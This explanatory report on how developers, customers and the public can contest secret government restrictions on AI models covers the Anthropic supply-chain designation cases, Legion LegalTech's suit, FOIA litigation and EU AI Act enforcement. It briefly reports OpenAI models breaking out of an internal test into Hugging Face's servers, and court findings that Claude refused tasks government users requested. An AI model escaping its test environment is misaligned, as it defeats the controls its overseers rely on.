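Even a quick hearing helps Calder little if nobody on its side can respond to the evidence. Courts have three main ways to give an excluded party some chance to respond without making the secrets public.

| Arrangement | Who answers the evidence | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The developer and its own engineers | Officials write it and can leave out the detail that matters |
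| Cleared counsel | The developer's own lawyer, who reads the classified file | The lawyer can't discuss it with the client, and the government controls clearances |
| Special advocate | A cleared lawyer whom the state appoints to represent the developer's interests | After reading the file, the advocate generally can't speak to the developer without permission |

A summary would suit a dispute about test results. If officials disclosed the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the computing budget, Calder's engineers could argue about elicitation without seeing the tasks. A summary saying only that the model "presents an unacceptable cyber risk" would be useless to them. In criminal trials, American judges may accept a summary of classified evidence only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. Civil cases have no such general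 rule.

Lawyers with security clearances can look for errors that officials would leave out of a summary. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have worked this way for years. But a lawyer will probably need an engineer to interpret benchmark results, and the engineer must have a clearance too. New clearances can take months, longer than many developers can delay a product launch. A developer that already does classified work for the government would have an advantage over a small competitor.

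Calder might have a stronger right to a summary of the classified evidence, or to a lawyer cleared to see it, in California than in Washington. In a 2012 case brought by Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury had violated due process by relying on classified evidence without considering either measure. The D.C. Circuit has not required either. Calder could sue in San Francisco, where Ninth Circuit rulings bind the judge. Al Haramain still lost that part of its case, because the court concluded that the extra procedure would not have changed the result.

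The United Kingdom created special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security and extended their use to civil cases generally in 2013. An advocate can challenge the secret evidence in a closed hearing and argue that officials should disclose more of it. But if that evidence included a report that a developer's model broke into a test network, the advocate could not ask the developer whether that version had a known fault unless the court agreed after hearing the government's objections.

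British judges have partly filled this gap by requiring officials to disclose the gist of their case. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet, must know enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2011 that this right doesn't apply in every kind of case, so a company fighting a commercial restriction can't be sure of getting the same disclosure.

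Companies can win in this system. In 2009 the UK Treasury barred Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from the British financial market over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck down the order in 2013. It held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before issuing the order, and that singling out one bank was arbitrary when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk. The court had held its first closed hearing because the government insisted that the judges read a secret judgment from a lower court. The judges found nothing in it that affected their decision.

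## What did the courts decide when Anthropic contested its supply-chain designations?

In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. The designations barred the department from buying Claude and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. They did not prevent Anthropic from releasing a model or selling it to the public. Anthropic challenged both designations. A federal judge in California struck one down in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

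### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and fire on it by itself.

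In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Both sides accepted that the department could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

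On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In social media posts the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice a day later. The department then gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

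### The two statutes

Officials had rarely used either statute. Lawfare, a legal publication, identified one earlier public case, from September 2025, in which the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The Defense Department's national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use for the agency's work |
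| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To congressional committees, explaining which less intrusive measures officials considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond before the decision |
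| Urgency exception | None; the statute does not require advance notice to the supplier | The agency head can delay notice for an urgent national security interest, then must give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable |
| Court | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Because of the last row, Anthropic had to sue twice, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

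### The California judgment

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. The injunction did not require the department to keep using Claude. Five months later, after the government had submitted its full record, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The government's entire explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model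 before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael repeated his warning about interference during an operation in a court declaration on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he wrote only about the risk from future versions of the model.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin objected that if distrust were enough, the Defense Secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute's limits would mean little.

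She also found that officials had broken the statute's procedural rules. Nothing in the record showed that they had considered a less intrusive measure, such as ending the contracts in the ordinary way, and Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress. The department's own regulations required its under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael had written it.

### Retaliation for speech

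The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says. Anthropic had to show that its speech substantially motivated the government's actions and that those actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

Much of the evidence of motive came from Hegseth and Michael. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

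The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. It also argued that Amodei's public criticism was not the problem, because officials kept negotiating after he made it. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations, and did not think officials would seek to work with a company they expected to sabotage its own product. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a security risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

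Officials wrote about Anthropic's rhetoric in the announcement and in the memo that was supposed to explain the risk, so it is hard to argue that only Amodei's refusal of the clause mattered. The timing is weaker evidence, because he refused the clause and criticised the department in the same statement, and a punishment the next day could have been a response to either.

Lin also found that the government had violated due process. It had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work without first telling the company what it was accused of. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. With earlier notice, it could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to installed models. The government had not shown that the matter was urgent, and it could not argue that secrecy prevented notice, because it had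 filed the whole record on the public docket.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin found that Anthropic had barely argued the point. But she decided to set aside Hegseth's designation and his order to contractors, and to issue a permanent injunction. The department could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

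The exclusion continued after the judgment because the section 4713 designation remained in force. On 3 September the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported the same day that the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic.

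### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. Three judges refused on 8 April, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. Anthropic had forecast losses of up to billions of dollars, but less was at stake because Judge Lin had already blocked the broader measures.

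In their April order, the judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, they called Anthropic's questions "novel and difficult", including the questions of what counts as a supply-chain risk and as an urgent national security interest. They scheduled an expedited hearing for 19 May.

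On 25 September the same three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Katsas also cited a recent dispute about whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

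Lin's account makes these incidents look less serious. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it, but Amodei confirmed to the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

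These details do not fully answer the concern Katsas raised at the hearing, that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". If software refuses a commander's order during an operation, the commander has a problem whatever the supplier intended. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But other companies' models are unpredictable too, so Rao's point alone can't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

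The majority rejected the First Amendment claim. It believed the department had made the designation because Anthropic refused to accept an essential contract term, which was a business decision, and not because Anthropic supported regulating AI.

### Notice after the decision

Section 4713 normally requires the agency to notify the supplier and consider its response before deciding. Hegseth used the exception for urgent cases. The majority held that the department still satisfied due process because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest it.

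The process took three months, and the exclusion applied throughout. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March but did not see the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). It asked the department to reconsider and told the court on 4 June that it had received a decision.

A chance to respond after the decision is worth less if the official has already made up his mind. Hegseth had written on 27 February that "This decision is final", and the government's lawyers in California said there was no doubt about his commitment to it. A reply in early March might not have changed his mind either, but it would have given him Anthropic's explanation of how its models work before he signed anything.

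The urgency is also open to doubt. Hegseth threatened the designation days in advance, and the department allowed up to 180 days to remove the software. The government can reply that software built into military systems takes time to replace, and that it had good reason to stop new uses immediately during a conflict. That would explain the long removal period, but not why officials could not have sent Anthropic the four-page memo with a short deadline for a reply.

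Five weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had taken a stricter view in a case brought by Hesai, which the department had labelled a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, that ruling requires the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it labels a company a security risk, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. The Anthropic ruling is easier to reconcile with *Hesai* if the government's need for urgency was real.

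### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson joined the April order but dissented in September over what counts as a supply-chain risk. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the statute's definition. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since the majority upheld the designation because it thought the definition applied.

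At the May hearing, she also said that she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The wording of section 4713 gives her conclusion considerable support. Its definition of supply-chain risk begins with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and ends with "otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it, which would limit manipulation to hostile or underhand conduct. Anthropic had put its two restrictions in a contract that the department could read. If an open restriction counts as manipulation, a software company whose licence caps the number of users might also be a supply-chain risk.

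The best textual argument for the majority is that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute but "adversary" in the older one, which suggests that it no longer required the supplier to be an enemy. But the change doesn't settle what that person must do, and a friendly supplier's employee could commit sabotage too. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

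### Why did the courts disagree?

The courts split partly because they applied differently worded definitions. Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert military systems, while the D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. A judge could consistently find that Anthropic met the broader definition but not the narrower one.

The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, even those unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. Measures that go so far beyond military software are easier to see as punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

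Neither difference fully explains the constitutional disagreement. Both courts applied the First and Fifth Amendments to designations that Hegseth signed on the same day after the same negotiations. Lin read the officials' statements as evidence that they wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas and Rao saw a buyer rejecting a supplier that would not accept its terms. Lin has the better evidence on motive, because Michael cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason for the higher risk. The majority has the stronger position on whether the department may refuse software with restrictions it doesn't want, but Lin agreed that it may.

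### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also claims the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions and with Lin's judgment. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

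The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The public docket showed no settlement when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated it on 16 November.

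The government also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides asked the court to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agreed with Lin on the Constitution, the two appeals courts would disagree, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take up the issue.

### What this means for a ban on releasing a model

The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not let officials ban a model's release, because section 4713 covers only government purchasing and related contract work. The government could not defend even Hegseth's order to contractors about their private business.

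The government also could not defend a release ban as a choice of supplier, though it could still ask for deference on national security. Courts give officials more latitude over the speech of employees and contractors, because any employer or customer needs some control over the people it works with. Lin held that this latitude did not apply to measures reaching far beyond government contracts, and the government's lawyer conceded the general point. Just Security similarly distinguishes operational judgements about military tools, which it says deserve substantial deference, from legal sanctions that pressure others to avoid a company. A release ban is much closer to such a sanction than to an operational judgement.

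The ruling on notice is more likely to help the government. Courts already let officials act before a hearing in a real emergency, and officials restricting a model could now cite this ruling too. The developer could answer that section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice and that other laws may not. It could also argue that delaying a hearing does much more harm when the whole public loses access. The department took three months to reconsider Anthropic's exclusion, while the June export controls on Fable 5 ended within three weeks.

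Lin's retaliation ruling would help a developer that could show officials had restricted its model because of the developer's public criticism. Few developers will have evidence as good as Hegseth's posts and Michael's memo. A short letter citing a classified hacking test would reveal much less about officials' motive, even if they were retaliating.

Neither ruling shows how a court would treat a disputed test result, because the designations did not depend on a benchmark score. Anthropic could also read and rebut Michael's claim about access to installed models, which a developer facing a classified assessment might not be able to do.

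## How can customers, researchers and the public contest a secret review?

Officials tell a developer when they restrict its model, but customers may find out only when the model stops working, and researchers and the public may never find out. Anyone who sues must show that the decision harmed them personally, and the case can end as soon as officials lift the restriction.

### Who is allowed to sue?

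Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), this requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer argued that the Constitution required the CIA to publish its spending. The Supreme Court held that he lacked standing because he had the same grievance as every other citizen. Someone who sued because the NSA's threshold is secret would probably lose for the same reason.

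Secrecy can also make an injury impossible to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was probably intercepting their calls abroad. They couldn't prove it because the targets were secret, and they lost 5–4. A company that suspects its competitors of getting a covered model early has a similar problem. Losing ground to a favoured competitor can count as an injury, but officials don't publish the list of trusted partners.

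A customer that has lost a working model is in a better position to sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because the rules predictably reduced fuel sales. American customers could have made a similar argument after the June shutdown, even though the Commerce Department's letter covered only foreign nationals. The government could have argued that Anthropic caused their harm, but a shutdown for everyone was predictable if officials really did give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

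The same reasoning could help some researchers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. An American university laboratory that lost access in the same way could cite its interrupted work as an injury, but a researcher who only wanted to check the government's test scores would have no comparable injury.

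### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft court documents. It sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington and asked the judge to set aside the Commerce Department's letter and grant a preliminary injunction. Anthropic did not join the case.

Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The Administrative Procedure Act claim faced the same obstacle as a developer's would, because Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act. The emergency powers claim may have mattered little, because the letter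 relied on other provisions.

Legion had stronger evidence of injury. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, described the shutdown under oath in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026). Two engineers were using Fable 5 when it stopped working without warning, and Rothrock was using it on four large projects. All of the company's software developers except Rothrock work from Canada, so the letter applied to them directly.

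The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". "Existential" seems too strong, since Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5. Its customers kept their service, and Anthropic's older models were still available. But standing doesn't require a threat to a company's survival, and Legion's loss of its best development tool for eighteen days was probably enough.

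The government withdrew the letter on 30 June, and Legion then dropped the case. No judge ruled on Legion's standing or on the legality of the shutdown. A claim for money might have allowed the case to continue, but the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't provide for damages.

Legion could have argued that officials might do the same thing again, as the man on the No Fly List did in *FBI v. Fikre*. A customer has more to prove than a developer, because it must show that officials are likely to restrict another model and that it will be using that model when they do. Legion tests every new generation of models, which would have helped. Judges differ in how much reassurance they require from the government. Law360's *DC Judge Will Take Gov't 'At Its Word' Trump's Fund Is Dead* reports that, in an unrelated dispute over a proposed $1.8 billion fund, a Washington judge refused an injunction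 because he "must take the government at its word" that the fund was dead.

After the shutdown ended, Rothrock still had to consider moving Legion's engineers from product development to backup systems, and could not tell customers whether the software might be "shut off overnight". These effects probably wouldn't give Legion standing to sue again. In *Clapper*, where the plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, the Supreme Court held that people can't create standing by paying to guard against a harm that may never happen.

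### How a records request works

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) avoids the problem of standing. Anyone can ask a federal agency for records without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. If the agency refuses or doesn't answer, the requester can sue without showing any other harm, but may have to appeal within the agency first. In court, the agency must prove that an exemption applies. The judge doesn't have to accept the agency's view and can read the records in private.

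A requester can't easily argue about a document it hasn't seen. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), courts have required agencies to describe each withheld record and explain the exemption claimed for it, usually in a list called a Vaughn index. Agencies must also release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

Delay is the main weakness of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and that the backlog also reached a record. Requesters with an urgent need can ask for expedited processing, and agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant it. Rothrock asked several agencies in June for records about the export controls, and the first to answer took 58 days to deny expedited processing.

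### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested records from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the text of the August framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the executive order's clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

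The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September. The group asked the court to order the agencies to release the records by the end of September.

Protect Democracy argued for speed because late disclosure would be useless. Officials apply the framework to each new model, and developers release models every few weeks or months. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group added that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

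The complaint also made an argument on behalf of researchers. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts of the incident. Protect Democracy argued that researchers working on this kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it. They might not have been able to tell from the framework either, because the tests themselves may be in the classified benchmark.

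The first records, 132 pages with nearly all of them blacked out, arrived within two weeks. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who received a copy from the group, found almost nothing in them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

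On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of records:

- the text of the framework
- the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE that officials had given to AI companies
- the documents naming the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the refusal as coming despite a September agreement between the two sides. But such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will answer, and leave it free to claim exemptions.

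The government's index revealed more than the 132 pages had. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secret under another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
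| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (trade secrets and confidential business information) |

Officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The first message came a day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again.

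The government identified the draft order as its record on legal authority. This suggests that the four agencies have no finished legal opinion on the framework, although the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue, might have one. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

### Will the exemptions hold?

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds. Exemption 1 is its strongest option for the framework, because judges generally accept an agency's decision to classify something if its explanation is plausible. But a White House official told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified, which makes the exemption harder to claim.

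Officials may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows this even after someone has requested a record, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. It also forbids classifying information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Alternatively, the official who spoke to a reporter in August may have been wrong, and courts rarely treat an anonymous remark to the press as an official disclosure. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when, and whether everyone at the August company briefing had a security clearance.

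The other exemptions fit the framework less well. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about threats and defences that companies share with officials. A set of procedures written by the government doesn't seem to be that kind of information. The protection for internal deliberation covers advice given before a decision, but officials had already finished the framework and shown it to companies.

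Exemption 5 also covers some presidential communications. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a district judge ordered the release of a directive on foreign aid that President Obama had circulated widely among agencies. She held that the presidential communications privilege did not protect a policy that officials were already carrying out. That directive was unclassified, though, so the ruling would help Protect Democracy only if Exemption 1, which covers classified records, did not apply.

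The government has a stronger case for withholding the other two sets of records. The draft order was part of a decision still being made and includes legal advice. The messages to companies draw on customer lists that developers supplied in confidence, which is the kind of information Exemption 4 protects. An excluded company such as Legion may therefore never learn from these records whether its competitors got early access.

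The easiest claim to doubt is that no part of the framework can be separated and released, because much of what it implements, such as the 30-day limit and the joint choice of partners, is already in the published executive order. Even a partial release would show outsiders which subjects the framework covers. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and none had been reported by early December. If Protect Democracy wins, it will get documents, but the court will not review any decision about a model.

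### Congress, auditors and whistleblowers

Several bodies outside the courts can see classified material that a customer can't. None can simply order officials to release a model.

| Route | Can it obtain classified material? | Can it publish anything? | Can it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Yes, if officials cooperate or obey a subpoena | Yes, with special procedures for classified material | Only indirectly, through hearings, funding or a new law |
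| Government Accountability Office | Often, with limits on intelligence records | Yes, in unclassified reports | No, it makes recommendations |
| Inspector general | Yes, within the agency it oversees | Yes, in unclassified reports | No, it makes recommendations |
| Whistleblower | Often has it already | Not classified material | No, but a complaint can start an investigation |
| Coalition of outside groups | No | Its own arguments and any records it obtains | No |

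Congress has the most power of these. At the July hearing, the head of BIS publicly explained the Fable 5 letter for the first time. Individual members can also request information by letter, as four did in June, but officials can ignore such requests. A subpoena is binding, but it normally needs the support of a committee's majority and can be slow to enforce. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021.

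Lawmakers can get faster results by withholding something the administration wants. GOLD EAGLE relies on legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information, which were due to expire on 30 September. Protect Democracy reports that a senior official said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress could refuse to extend the protections until it sees the terms of participation. This would put less pressure on the model review than on GOLD EAGLE, because the review doesn't obviously need those protections.

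The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It could check whether testers followed their own procedures and treated developers alike. It can sue an agency for records, except those about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, which might include some of the NSA's work. GAO also gives opinions on whether an agency document is a "rule" that should have been sent to Congress. In 2017 it concluded that bank regulators' guidance on risky corporate loans was such a rule. A similar finding about the framework would let Congress vote on a resolution to reject it, which the president could veto.

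Inspectors general investigate their own agencies. The NSA's inspector general could compare the director's decision on a model with the test results, and the Commerce Department's could ask what evidence BIS had before it sent the Fable 5 letter. But the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy belong to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

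These investigators often depend on someone inside the agency to tell them where to look. An NSA tester who sees a supervisor change a model's score can report it to an inspector general and, through a procedure Congress created in 1998, to the congressional intelligence committees. The procedure covers serious abuses and violations of law, but not policy disagreements, so it would probably not help a tester who merely thought the threshold was too low. In either case, giving the classified results to a newspaper could be a crime.

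Groups with no access to the evidence can still apply political pressure, as the left-right coalition did on 9 September in a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter. The signatories argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers AI legislation, and that governing AI without accountability would lose the public's trust. In announcing the letter, the organisers called the framework the only federal check on models before deployment, a claim that overlooks CAISI's testing agreements.

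The coalition's breadth makes it harder for the White House to dismiss the request as partisan, but the government has not released the framework. Seven weeks after the letter, it told Protect Democracy that it would withhold the entire document.

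## How do other governments and US states review and restrict AI models?

The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and several US states also oversee frontier models, but with very different powers. The EU can order a model off the market under a law written partly for that purpose. China makes developers pass a review before they launch a service to the public. The UK relies on developers' consent, while California, New York and Illinois mostly make developers disclose what they are doing. The differences that matter to a developer are what the government publishes, who tests the model, who can stop it, what notice the developer gets, and who hears an appeal.

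### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", the potential to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples of such harm. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training material. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them and reduce the dangers they find.

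The 2024 text of the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure is crude because a model trained with less computing power could be better at hacking. But the threshold is public, and a developer can work out before training ends whether its model will cross it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The NSA's classified threshold may measure dangerous abilities more directly, but developers have no comparable way to check whether their models cross it.

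### From a question to a recall

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and usually starts by asking for documents. *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

The AI Office can test the model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives, if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to run the tests. A request for access must give reasons and state the fines for refusing.

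*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lists model weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs the model among the things testers may access, and allows them at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. This helps keep the test questions secret, but leaves the developer without its own record if it later wants to argue that the testers used the wrong settings.

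Developers can object to an expert who lacks independence. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, it lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €300 million.

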